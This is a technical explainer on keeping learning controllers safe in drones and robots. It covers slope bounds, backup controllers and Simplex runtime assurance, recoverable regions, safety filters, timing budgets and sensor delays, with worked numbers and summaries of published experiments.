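An underestimated slope can cause a violation at the first step. If the drone's margin can change by 4 per unit instead of the assumed 2, a move of 0.4 units can reduce it by 1.6. A drone that starts with a true margin of 0.8 could then end 0.8 beyond the limit. The first measurement can't reveal the error, because the slope can't be estimated from a single setting.

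Capping the step size gives some protection when the slope bound is wrong. If the true margin starts at 1.0 and falls by 4 per unit, the limit lies 0.25 units away. If the drone moves at most 0.1 units at a time and its measurements are accurate, it finds margins of 0.6 and then 0.2, and stops there because the remaining margin is no larger than the uncertainty. But the cap also slows the drone when the slope bound is correct, so it covers 0.3 units in half an hour instead of 1.2.

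Sui and colleagues note that a program can also drop the slope bound and permit any setting whose own lower confidence bound passes the limit. This can expand the set faster, but safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process, including its assumption about how smoothly the score varies. The 2026 review warns that such model settings can be estimated poorly when there are few measurements, as there are early in learning. It also reports safety violations caused by wrong model settings and describes a variant, LoSBO, that relies on a known slope bound instead.

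Measurement noise can cause the same kind of error. A machine may vibrate more irregularly near its limit, but many models assume that the noise is equally large at every setting. If the drone's uncertainty near its limit is 0.6 instead of 0.2, a measured margin of 1.0 justifies a step of only 0.2 units, half the step the program would permit. A sensor that always reads 0.3 too high is worse, because repeated measurements reduce the program's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

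Engineers can estimate the noise by measuring the starting setting several times before learning begins, as the review suggests. Five repeats would take the drone 50 minutes, which is longer than the whole mission, so engineers would have to take these measurements before the mission.

The program can also adjust its caution after each trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that widens the confidence interval after a violation and narrows it slightly after each safe trial. With a target of one violation in 20 trials, it takes 19 safe trials to undo the adjustment from one violation. The rule can correct a badly chosen b, but the program learns from violations and accepts a certain rate of them, so the rule is unsuitable where a single violation would destroy the machine.

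### When the safe region moves

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its permitted set. That is reasonable if the machine stays the same, but a setting can become unsafe as parts wear or the weather changes.

A designer who knows how fast the margin can fall can include that rate in the rule. If the drone's margin may fall by 0.02 a minute, it may be 0.2 lower than measured by the end of the next 10-minute trial. The permitted step shrinks from 0.4 to (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3 units, and the drone covers 0.9 units in half an hour instead of 1.2. After 40 minutes, the measurement no longer shows that even the original setting is safe. If the margin could fall by 0.08 a minute, the drone could not move at all, because the whole margin might be gone by the end of the next trial.

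*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a method that includes time in its statistical model. In a comparison at three moments, every setting TVSafeOpt permitted was safe, while SafeOpt permitted some unsafe ones.

Some changes are too sudden for a gradual correction, such as when a drone picks up a load. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) assumes that engineers know one backup setting that, like its close neighbours, stays safe under all the expected conditions. After a change, the learner can return to this setting and expand again from there. A short mission limits how far it can then expand. If the drone has to start again after 20 minutes, it has time for one more measurement and can move at most 0.4 units from the backup setting.

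## Reserving time to recover from a bad action

Even a cautious learner can try a bad action if a slope bound or a worst-case time is wrong. A backup controller can then prevent harm, but only if it takes over while there is still time to recover. The designer must therefore work out how long recovery takes and make the learner hand over control that long before harm would occur.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

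In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which current systems still build on. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine. A switch gives control to a simple, verified backup controller before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the backup and gains the features of the complex controller. A learner that is still exploring can serve as the complex controller.

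Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a faster, more complicated one. The system gives the fast program a time limit and checks its answer. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list. Suppose the fast program is allowed 10 milliseconds and the slow one needs up to 200. The system can guarantee a sorted list within 210 milliseconds, plus the time for the check, but not within 200.

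A program can easily check that a list is in order, but it often can't check that a steering command is the right one. Sha's switch therefore applies a weaker test, rejecting only commands that might make the machine unstable. It accepts all others, good or bad, so a learner is free to experiment. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

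The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average speed, that left less than three and a half seconds before impact.

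Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it lets engineers change the main controller without repeating the safety verification.

### Where recovery is still possible

A machine can be within its safety limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but if its brakes slowed it by 5 metres per second every second, it would need about 200 metres to stop.

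The recoverable region contains the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions. With the backup in control, the machine must stay within its limits for a set period, then finish in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. For a car, that state might be standing still. The region is smaller than the set of safe states because it has to allow for the machine's inertia, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

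Suppose a robot has an obstacle d = 15 metres ahead and can brake at a = 5 m/s². Its brakes take effect τ seconds after the first sign of danger. It travels vτ metres during that delay and another v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop in time only if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest speed the learner may try:

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

The formula assumes constant speed during the delay. A learner might be accelerating when the danger appears, so the last column of the table allows for an acceleration of up to 3 m/s² until the brakes take effect.

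| Reaction delay (s) | Highest speed, steady (m/s) | Highest speed, accelerating (m/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 1.0 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

With a reaction delay of one second, the robot would need brakes twice as strong to travel at a steady 10 m/s. A fast reaction also reduces the harm an unpredictable learner can do, because the learner has less time to accelerate.

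At 10 m/s, with a delay of half a second and two seconds of braking, the recovery time is 2.5 seconds. The robot covers 15 metres in that time, so its buffer zone is the last 15 metres before the obstacle. At 5 m/s, the buffer zone is only the last 5 metres. The learner can therefore experiment close to obstacles if the robot moves slowly.

### Deciding when to switch

The switch must check whether the machine is still in the recoverable region. Engineers can calculate part of this region in advance, often as an ellipsoid, an ellipse extended to more dimensions. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a state x is recoverable if xᵀPx < 1, where P is a table of numbers that depends on the backup. The check takes a few multiplications, so it easily fits into a control period. Engineers also commonly shrink the region by the furthest the state can move in one period. A robot moving at 10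 m/s and checked every tenth of a second needs an extra metre of margin.

But an ellipsoid can leave out many recoverable states. An ellipse inside a square covers at most 79 percent of it. With ten quantities that each have their own limits, that maximum falls to about 0.25 percent. The ellipsoid mostly leaves out states where several quantities are high at once, and a learner may have good reasons to visit them.

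Calculating during operation leaves the learner more freedom. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a program repeatedly calculates every state a self-driving vehicle could reach within a short time. If any of these states overlaps with an obstacle or a place another vehicle could reach, a safety controller takes over. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), adding such a calculation to the older method greatly enlarged the region in which the unverified controller could operate.

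At each step, model predictive shielding simulates running the learner's next command for one control period and then letting the backup controller take over. It accepts the command only if the simulated machine stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where the backup can hold it. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, which is safe because the previous check already showed that it can recover from the present state.

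Suppose the robot is moving at 11.7 m/s, 15 metres from the obstacle, with a check every tenth of a second and brakes that act at once. If the learner commands a constant speed, the robot will have 13.8 metres left at the next check and need 13.7 to stop, so the program accepts the command. If it commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the robot will have 13.8 metres left but need 14.4, so the program rejects the command.

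Model predictive shielding can be too cautious because it allows a command only if the machine could still be rescued one step later. Consider a cart moving at 2 m/s towards a 4-metre traffic lane that it may cross but must not stop in. The lane begins half a metre ahead, and the cart needs 0.4 metres to stop. If it drives for another tenth of a second and then brakes, it stops just inside the lane. The program therefore makes it brake now, and the cart never crosses, although it could have driven across safely.

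Kim and colleagues describe gatekeeper, a method that looks for the latest safe moment to switch. It would find that the cart can drive for 2.1 seconds or more and then stop on the far side. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the learner in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and often in more. But gatekeeper has to predict the learner's actions over those two seconds. If the learner explores at random, the designer has to fix its random choices in advance, or the prediction will be wrong.

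*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a general trade-off between the computing time a switching rule needs and how cautious it is. Some designs check whole sequences of commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if the check doesn't finish in time.

### A student, a teacher and a trigger

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes a system that learns from each rescue, whereas the learner in an ordinary Simplex system gains nothing from being rescued. The "student" is a neural network that learns by reinforcement while the robot is working. The "teacher" is a backup controller based on a physical model of the robot, and it is responsible only for safety. A "trigger" switches control between them.

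The trigger compares each measured quantity with its safety limit. In one experiment, a robot could pitch forwards or backwards by up to 57 degrees, but the student was in control only up to 60 percent of that, or about 34 degrees. The buffer zone lay between the two angles. Mao and colleagues say the buffer is necessary because the teacher usually can't turn the robot back immediately. Computation, communication, the interval between sensor readings and the response of the motors all add delay.

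When the robot reaches the buffer zone, the teacher updates its physical model from the latest sensor reading and chooses a target well inside the student's region. In this experiment, the target for a robot pitched at 34 degrees was about 5 degrees. The teacher then calculates how strongly to respond to each error and steers the robot towards the target. This calculation must finish in time for the next command. The student regains control once the robot is back in the student's region.

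The system stores every step of a rescue: the state, the teacher's action, the reward and the next state. It keeps these records apart from the student's own experience, because dangerous situations are rare and would otherwise make up little of the data. Each time the student updates its network, it uses a batch of L stored steps, of which

⌈L(ρ₁V + ρ₂)⌉

come from rescues, up to a maximum of L. V is 0 at the target state and rises to 1 near the safety limits, and the designer chooses ρ₁ and ρ₂. In an experiment with a cart balancing a pole, the student used only rescue data whenever V was above 0.09. It became much safer in an unusual part of the track than a student that drew from a single store. In the rough-terrain experiment described below, however, the number of rescue steps varied only between 26 and 31 in a batch of 512, so the adjustment can have made little difference there.

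An earlier system, *Runtime Learning Machine* (2025), also has a student and a teacher, but it puts all the data in one store and samples from it evenly. Its student adds a learned command to a fixed one based on physics, so the system has to correct only the learned part. If the fixed part is 6, the learned part 3 and the teacher's command 4, the system records −2 instead of 3 for the learned part. The student's region is an ellipsoid inside the safety limits, and the teacher takes over when the robot leaves it.

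### Results on real and simulated robots

Mao and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s, then had it continue learning on a real floor at 0.35 m/s. The robot had to keep its height within 12 centimetres of a target and its speed within 0.6 m/s of the commanded speed. A learner trained in the simulator with varied delays and friction could not keep the real robot safe, but the student with the teacher stayed safe throughout.

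The researchers switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20, each lasting 15 seconds. By episode 20, the student had trained in the simulator and then learned on the robot for five minutes, and it could keep the robot safe by itself. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single short episode.

With the teacher available, the robot also coped with kicks, a side push, a sudden load of about 4 pounds on its back and a fault in its computer platform. The researchers combined these with random disturbances to the student's commands.

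In a second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with patches of ice. This student learned from scratch, and the researchers compared the systems after 4,500 episodes of training.

| System | Waypoints | Outcome | Time (s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Older runtime assurance | 2 | fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | hit an obstacle | – | – |
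| Teacher alone | 4 | finished | 55.5 | 26,818 |
| Student and teacher | 4 | finished | 45.3 | 21,742 |

The student took 18 percent less time than the teacher. It used almost the same power, so it saved energy mainly by finishing sooner. Mao and colleagues give one figure for each system and no measure of variation, so the difference in time could be partly due to chance.

The two older systems failed even though both had a backup controller. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed physical models those controllers used. With a fixed model, their own teacher could not keep the robot safe on ground covered with stones. It succeeded with a continually updated model, even when the robot received sudden kicks.

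### Whether the learner comes to depend on the backup

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion when a backup rescues it. Suppose the learner accelerates towards a wall and the backup brakes. If the program stores the learner's command with the outcome, the data will link accelerating towards a wall to a safe stop. The learner may then keep accelerating towards walls and rely on the backup every time.

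In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learners to study this and other effects of a backup. In one task, the learner had to keep a pendulum upright. In another, it had to steer a simulated spacecraft from at least 100 metres away to within 20 metres of a second one and arrive at less than 0.2 m/s, under a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached. The researchers tested each trained policy 100 times with the backup and 100 times without it.

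The table gives success rates for a learning method called PPO, with a backup that simulated each rescue. Some learners received a penalty during training whenever the backup stepped in.

| Task | Penalty for rescues | With backup | Without backup |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
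| Docking in 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, the learners clearly depended on the backup, and the penalty reduced that dependence but did not eliminate it. In 3D docking with a penalty, the learners performed at least as well without the backup as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learners sometimes become dependent, partly by chance, since those with the same settings but different random starting values turned out differently.

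A high success rate can hide a learner's dependence on its backup. The researchers also trained learners with another backup, which used a region calculated in advance, and then removed it for testing. Learners trained without a penalty docked in 83 percent of 2D tests, but they broke a safety limit in about 155 of 230 steps on average. Learners trained with a penalty docked in 89 percent of tests and broke a limit in only 1.2 steps on average, but they took about 700 steps, three times as long, because they obeyed the speed limit. A designer who tests for dependence should therefore count violations as well as completed tasks.

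Whether storing the backup's action instead of the learner's solves the problem depends on the learning method. PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its own current policy. When it learned from the backup's actions, it scored 851 out of 1,000 on the pendulum with the backup and 307 without it. SAC, which can learn from other controllers' actions, scored 985 with or without the backup. Mao and colleagues' student also uses a method that can learn from other controllers' actions. The pendulum is the only useful comparison here, however, because SAC almost never succeeded at 2D docking under any arrangement.

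The student's tests without the teacher suggest that learning from rescues can make the student independent. In the cart-and-pole experiment, the teacher rarely had to step in after 50 episodes. This is better evidence than the single episode on the real robot, although it comes from a much simpler machine.

Dependence on a backup matters less if it always stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not reduce final performance if the same filter stays on during deployment. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy that trained without the filter's effects earned less reward because it had not adapted to them. *SAFTER* (2026) cites earlier findings that training with the filter helps a policy allow for the filter's corrections and learn from less data.

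In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner also decided how long to wait between control updates. When balancing a pendulum, it waited 0.385 seconds on average with the backup, and 0.266 seconds without the backup or the penalty for using it. The backup allowed the learner to act less often, which is useful as long as the backup works.

Each rescue is also a chance for the backup to fail. If it fails once in 100,000 rescues, a learner that needs 100 rescues an hour will have an accident about every 1,000 hours, while one that needs a single rescue an hour will have an accident about every 100,000 hours. Reducing rescues is therefore worthwhile even if the backup will stay in place.

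### When the backup cannot recover

The recoverable region is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. Suppose the robot approaches the obstacle at 10 m/s with a delay of half a second, but a wet floor reduces its braking from 5 to 3 m/s². The switch acts at 15 metres, as designed, and the robot hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. To stop in time on the wet floor, it would have had to approach at 8.1 m/s or less.

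Mao and colleagues assume that the teacher's model is wrong by no more than a fixed amount. Their system checks this by comparing the last predicted state with the measured one. If the error is too large, it adds a correction to the teacher's command. This helps with persistent errors, such as those caused by an unexpected load. But the correction comes one step late, and it can only change what the motors can influence, so it can't give a robot more grip on ice.

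The published settings for both four-legged robots also do not meet the conditions of the safety proof. With each safety limit scaled to 1, the teacher on the real robot takes over at 0.6 and aims for 0.18. The proof applies only within 0.3 of that target, up to 0.48, so the takeover point is outside this range. On the simulated robot, the proof applies only up to 0.39. Elsewhere, the paper gives the real robot's takeover point as 0.3, which meets this condition but violates the condition on the size of the model error. Only the settings for the cart and pole meet both conditions. The robots' good results are therefore experimental evidence and are not backed by a proof.

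Where the proof applies, it shows that the machine eventually returns to the student's region, but not how long that takes. If the model is exact, a measure of the distance from the target shrinks by at least 10 percent at each step. At 30 steps a second, it would halve in about a quarter of a second. Model errors slow this down. A designer with a hard deadline has to calculate separately the longest time a rescue could take.

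The backup also has to run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, the backup runs within its time limits, and it works correctly despite any faults the design is meant to tolerate. A learner that shares a processor with the backup can make it miss its time limits by using too much computing time. If that delays the brakes by a further 0.2 seconds, the robot hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

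Even a successful rescue can make the task late. If the backup stops the robot from 10 m/s and the robot then accelerates at 3 m/s² back to that speed, it arrives about 2.7 seconds later than if it had not stopped. A robot with 10 seconds to spare can be rescued three times and still finish on time. After the third rescue, the learner should avoid any experiment that might need another.

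## Finishing the safety check before the command is due

Shields and backup controllers protect a machine only if their calculations finish before the next command is due. If a program is still checking the learner's action at that moment, it has to reject the action and send a command already known to be safe, because waiting would miss the deadline and sending the unchecked action would give up the protection. An action that the program can't check in time is therefore not permitted in that control period, even if a longer calculation would have shown it to be harmless.

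### A time budget for one command

Suppose a robot must send a command every 20 milliseconds. The table gives an illustrative budget.

| Step | Usual time (ms) | Worst-case time (ms) | Time allowed (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read the sensors and estimate the state | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Choose a command with the policy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check the command | 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Send the command to the motors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
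| Slack | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 32 | 20 |

The robot usually finishes the safety check in 6 milliseconds, but in the worst case it needs 32. The other steps and the slack take up 10 of the 20 milliseconds before the command is due, so the check can take at most 10. The slack covers small unforeseen delays, such as an interruption by the operating system.

Because the deadline is hard, the check's worst-case time matters, not its average. A check that always takes 9 milliseconds fits the budget, while one that usually takes 2 but occasionally takes 25 does not. Slow checks may also come at bad moments, because a program that searches for a safe command often needs more steps when the machine is close to several limits at once. A timing test on an open floor could therefore miss them.

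### A safe command in reserve

The program must store a safe command before it begins the check, because it may have no time to calculate one afterwards. In the budget above, the program stops an unfinished check 15 milliseconds into the period. If it then needed 4 milliseconds to calculate a backup command and 2 to send it, the command would be 1 millisecond late.

Model predictive shielding already simulates the backup taking over after each command, so the program can store the backup's commands from that simulation. If the next check runs out of time, the program sends the first stored command, and if the following check does too, it sends the second. Repeating the last command instead could be unsafe, since that command may have been to accelerate towards a wall. The program must store enough commands to bring the robot to a stop. A robot moving at 2 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.4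 seconds, or 20 commands, to stop.

Stopping slow checks limits what the learner can explore. If one check in 10,000 runs out of time, the robot brakes for a moment every 200 seconds. If one in ten does, it brakes five times a second, and the learner can hardly ever carry out a sequence of its own actions. The learner may also miss particular actions entirely, since if a certain kind of turn always takes too long to check, it never finds out what that turn does.

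### Calculating the nearest safe command

A shield can check every action on a short list, but it can't check every possible speed or steering angle. For these, designers use a safety filter, which changes the learner's command only as much as safety requires. Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function.

The designer first chooses a safety function h, which is positive inside the safety limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay 20 centimetres from a wall, h can be its distance from a line 20 centimetres in front of the wall. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

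dh/dt ≥ −αh

The closer the robot is to the line, the more slowly it may approach. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at 1 metre per second from 0.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 0.1 metres away. If it always goes as fast as the filter allows, the distance halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero. A larger α lets the robot approach faster, but it must be able to brake harder. This version assumes that the robot can change its velocity almost instantly. For a heavier machine, h must also include the speed, because the stopping distance depends on speed.

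The filter now looks for the velocity v closest to the learner's velocity u that meets the condition:

minimise ‖v − u‖² subject to a·v ≥ b

Here a is the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest, and b is −αh. If u already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the answer is

v = u + (b − a·u)a / ‖a‖²

Suppose the robot is half a metre from the line and the learner proposes moving at 2 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 1 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The robot therefore keeps moving along the wall, and the learner still observes the results of most of what it proposed.

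### Movement between samples

The condition on h assumes that the program updates the command continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. A real program measures the state, sends a command and holds it until the next one. According to *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), meeting the condition only when the program measures the state is not enough for safety.

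For example, suppose a robot must stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 metre and is moving along the edge at 2 metres per second. At that instant it is not moving away from the centre, so the filter accepts the command. But the robot then travels 4 centimetres in a straight line before the next command, which takes it 0.8 millimetres outside the circle. In the next period the filter steers it back a little, while the straight-line motion carries it outwards again. With α = 2, the two effects balance when the robot is about 2 centimetres outside the circle, or about 10 centimetres if the control period is 100 milliseconds.

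Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a limit on this error for a robot that sets its velocity directly. After k periods of length T,

h ≥ (1 − αT)ᵏh₀ − μ/(αT)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one period. In the example, μ is 0.8 millimetres and αT is 0.04, so the last term is 2 centimetres. The designer can therefore draw the circle 2 centimetres further in.

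Other methods put the margin into the condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a constant to the condition at each sample and proves that the system then stays safe between samples. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations and keeps them small by sampling fast. But a shorter sampling period leaves less time for the check. In the budget above, the other steps and the slack already take 10 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond period would leave no time for it.

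### Formulas and fast solvers

The easiest way to meet the deadline is to use a formula, because it takes the same few multiplications every time. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) combined a formula with a small neural network. The network estimated how strongly each part of the command would change a safety measurement, such as the distance to a wall, over the next step. If the predicted measurement broke the limit, the formula moved the command just far enough to meet it.

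In four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, the learner never broke a limit. Learners that received only a penalty broke limits in every task. However, the network first needed data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each of these episodes ended early if the simulated object crossed a limit, so a real machine would need a backup controller to protect it during this stage.

The filter also needed room to act. In the task with a ball in a cube, it began correcting when the ball's distance from any side fell to a tenth of the cube's width, so the learner was unrestricted in only 51 percent of the volume.

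The formula's main weakness is that it assumes at most one limit matters at a time. Suppose a robot near a corner may approach each wall at no more than 1 metre per second, and the learner proposes 2 towards one wall and 1.5 towards the other. The formula corrects only the larger excess, so the robot still approaches the second wall at 1.5. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tasks, but note that a program could instead try every combination of limits that might matter. With ten limits, of which two can matter at once, the program would have 45 pairs to try, which is more work but still a fixed amount.

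For harder problems, engineers use a solver, a program that improves its answer step by step. Mao and colleagues wrote one called ECVXCONE for the backup controller in Real-DRL. On a desktop computer, ECVXCONE took 13.81 milliseconds and used just under 10 megabytes of memory, compared with 49.15 milliseconds and 485 megabytes for a general-purpose Python tool.

That is a large improvement, but it would not fit the 10 milliseconds available in the example. The researchers also do not present these figures as worst-case times, and a robot's own computer may be slower than a desktop. This solver works out how strongly the backup should respond once a rescue has begun, and does not check each of the learner's commands. A robot with a 20-millisecond period would therefore need a stored response to use until the answer is ready. A solver can handle several limits together, but its running time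 is unpredictable, so the designer has to stop it when its time is up.

### Training with the filter and leaving it out later

CBF-RL performs the safety calculation only during training. In a simulator, a filter corrects the learner's commands, and the learner receives a penalty for proposing commands that need correction. The trained policy then runs without the filter.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

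| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Without the penalty, the learner came to depend on the filter and did worse without it than a learner with no safety training. Adding the penalty helped a lot, but leaving out the filter still raised the failure rate from 1 percent to 7.3 percent, which is far too high for a hard safety limit.

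The penalty also accounts for most of the final policy's safety. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent could easily be chance. The difference grew to about four points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training, so the filter seems to help in less predictable conditions. The filter's clearer benefit was preventing violations during training.

The researchers also trained a humanoid robot that had to produce a command every 20 milliseconds. Deployed without a filter, it avoided obstacles even when its operator steered it towards them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps, which a policy trained without the safety terms could not do. These are good demonstrations, but they do not replace the guarantee.

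Computing time is a weak reason to leave out this filter, since with one limit it needs only the short formula above. Yang and colleagues give the better reason that an explicit filter depends on a real robot's noisy estimate of its own state. A designer who has time to compute the formula could still keep the filter on, with a margin for the noise.

### Learning when the next decision is needed

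The learner can also act less often. In *Learning When to Act*, released in May 2026, it chooses one of eight intervals to wait between commands. A safety check predicts where the machine will be at the end of that interval. If the predicted position is too close to a limit, the backup controller acts instead and the program uses the shortest interval.

At its best setting, the learner waited an average of 0.397 seconds between commands for a pendulum, 0.308 for a cart balancing a pole and 0.281 for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. A classical method, which calculates the longest wait its stability rule allows, averaged 0.202, 0.212 and 0.080 seconds. The learner's longer waits were safe only because it chose when to use them. A standard controller that waited the learner's average time before every command lost control of all three machines within a few seconds.

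The drawback is less precise control. Over a run, the pendulum's deviation from upright was about 23 times as large as with the classical method, and the drone's horizontal deviation was about 16 times as large. The machine also can't react during a wait. If a gust pushes a drone sideways at 1 metre per second just after a command, the drone may drift almost 30 centimetres before the next one.

Long waits free the processor for other work, but they don't relax the deadline for the check. The backup acts at the shortest interval, 40 or 50 milliseconds in these tests, so the check has to finish within that time. All the results come from simulations of machines holding a known position. In a more realistic simulation of a drone in three dimensions, the learner waited an average of 0.302 seconds and didn't need the backup, but the proof did not cover the backup at the chosen interval.

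### Where the learning runs

Since a learner can delay safety code that shares its processor, designers often run the two separately.

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a system that does this on a small computer carried by the robot. The safety code runs on the main processor 200 to 1,000 times a second. The learner runs on the graphics processor, which suits neural networks, 10 to 20 times a second. Even at 200 and 20 times a second, the safety code can act ten times for each decision the learner makes, so a late decision does not hold it up. The two processors are part of one device and may compete for memory, so engineers still have to measure worst-case times with both of them busy.

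Learning in the cloud would give the robot far more computing power, but Cai and colleagues argue against it for robots in forests and disaster areas, where the wireless connection may be slow or absent. The objection is strongest for the safety check, because if a message takes 100 milliseconds to reach a server and return, five control periods pass. Policy updates can wait longer, so a robot could send its data to a server and keep using its old policy until a new one arrives, as long as the robot itself chooses and checks every command. It would adapt more slowly, and it would stop adapting whenever it lost the connection.

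The researchers tested their system on a four-legged robot that learned to walk along a forest path using camera images. In 20 trips, it never fell or hit anything, and it finished 19. Real-DRL and a system with model predictive shielding each finished 10. These results are encouraging, but 20 trips without a fall or collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent per trip. The comparison also provides little evidence about where learning should run, because the new system chose its training data differently and blended the learner's commands with remembered rescues.

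### When the data arrive late

A check can finish on time and still be wrong because its data are old. In the 20-millisecond example, the robot reads its sensors at the start of a period, sends the command by the end of it and holds that command for another 20 milliseconds. By then the reading is 40 milliseconds old, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second has travelled 8 centimetres. If its camera images arrive over a network that adds 100 milliseconds, the distance is 28 centimetres.

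The designer can add that distance to the safety margin, or the program can predict the robot's present position from the commands it has already sent, in which case the margin only has to cover the prediction error. But the program can't predict people's movements in the same way. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 21 centimetres in 140 milliseconds, and the margin has to allow for that.

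Late data also make learning harder. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the learner sees the present state. With a delay, the same reading can call for different commands, depending on which earlier commands have yet to take effect. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, reviews five groups of methods for dealing with this:

- adding recent readings and commands to the learner's input
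- using a neural network with a memory
- predicting the present state
- training with many different delays
- enforcing safety limits explicitly

According to the survey, only the last of the five groups offers strong safety guarantees. A safety filter needs the right state as much as the learner does, so it makes sense to combine it with one of the other methods, as Alves Neto recommends. The survey also advises keeping computing time well below the sampling period and lists formal stability guarantees for learners with delays as a largely unsolved problem.

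In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm delays can do. They trained a driving policy in a highway simulator that paused for each decision, then tested it in a version where traffic kept moving during the delay. They also tested a switch that handed control to simpler, rule-based controllers when the delay grew too long. The table gives the probability that the car left its lane.

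| Delay (s) | Fixed delay | Random delay with this average | Random delay, with switch |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.63% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 23.2% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.25 | 24.4% | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| 0.30 | 54.2% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

The average delay was a poor guide to the risk. At an average of 0.1 seconds, random delays caused about 60 times as many lane departures as fixed delays, because some of them were much longer. At 0.2 seconds and above, random delays did less harm than fixed ones, probably because many of them were short enough for the policy to handle.

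A backup that starts on time is still unsafe if it ignores one of the safety limits. With random delays averaging 0.3 seconds, 90% of cases had a time to collision above 37.7 seconds with the switch, compared with 12.7 seconds without it. But the switch also made the car leave its lane more often at every delay, because the rule-based controllers considered only the distance and time to other vehicles.

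Engineers can find such problems before a road test with model checking, in which a program works through a model's possible states and calculates how likely each outcome is. Su and colleagues modelled the switch with clocks for the delays and compared two rule-based controllers, each taking over after 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. For random delays averaging 0.2 seconds, the lowest probability of leaving the lane with any mix of these four settings was 16.4 percent, compared with 11.5 percent without the switch. No choice of switching time would have solved the problem, so the designer needed a different backup.

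For the mix the researchers chose, the model predicted 17.2 percent, the same as the simulation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had estimated many of the model's probabilities in the same simulator. But the results stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed those probabilities by up to 15 percent.

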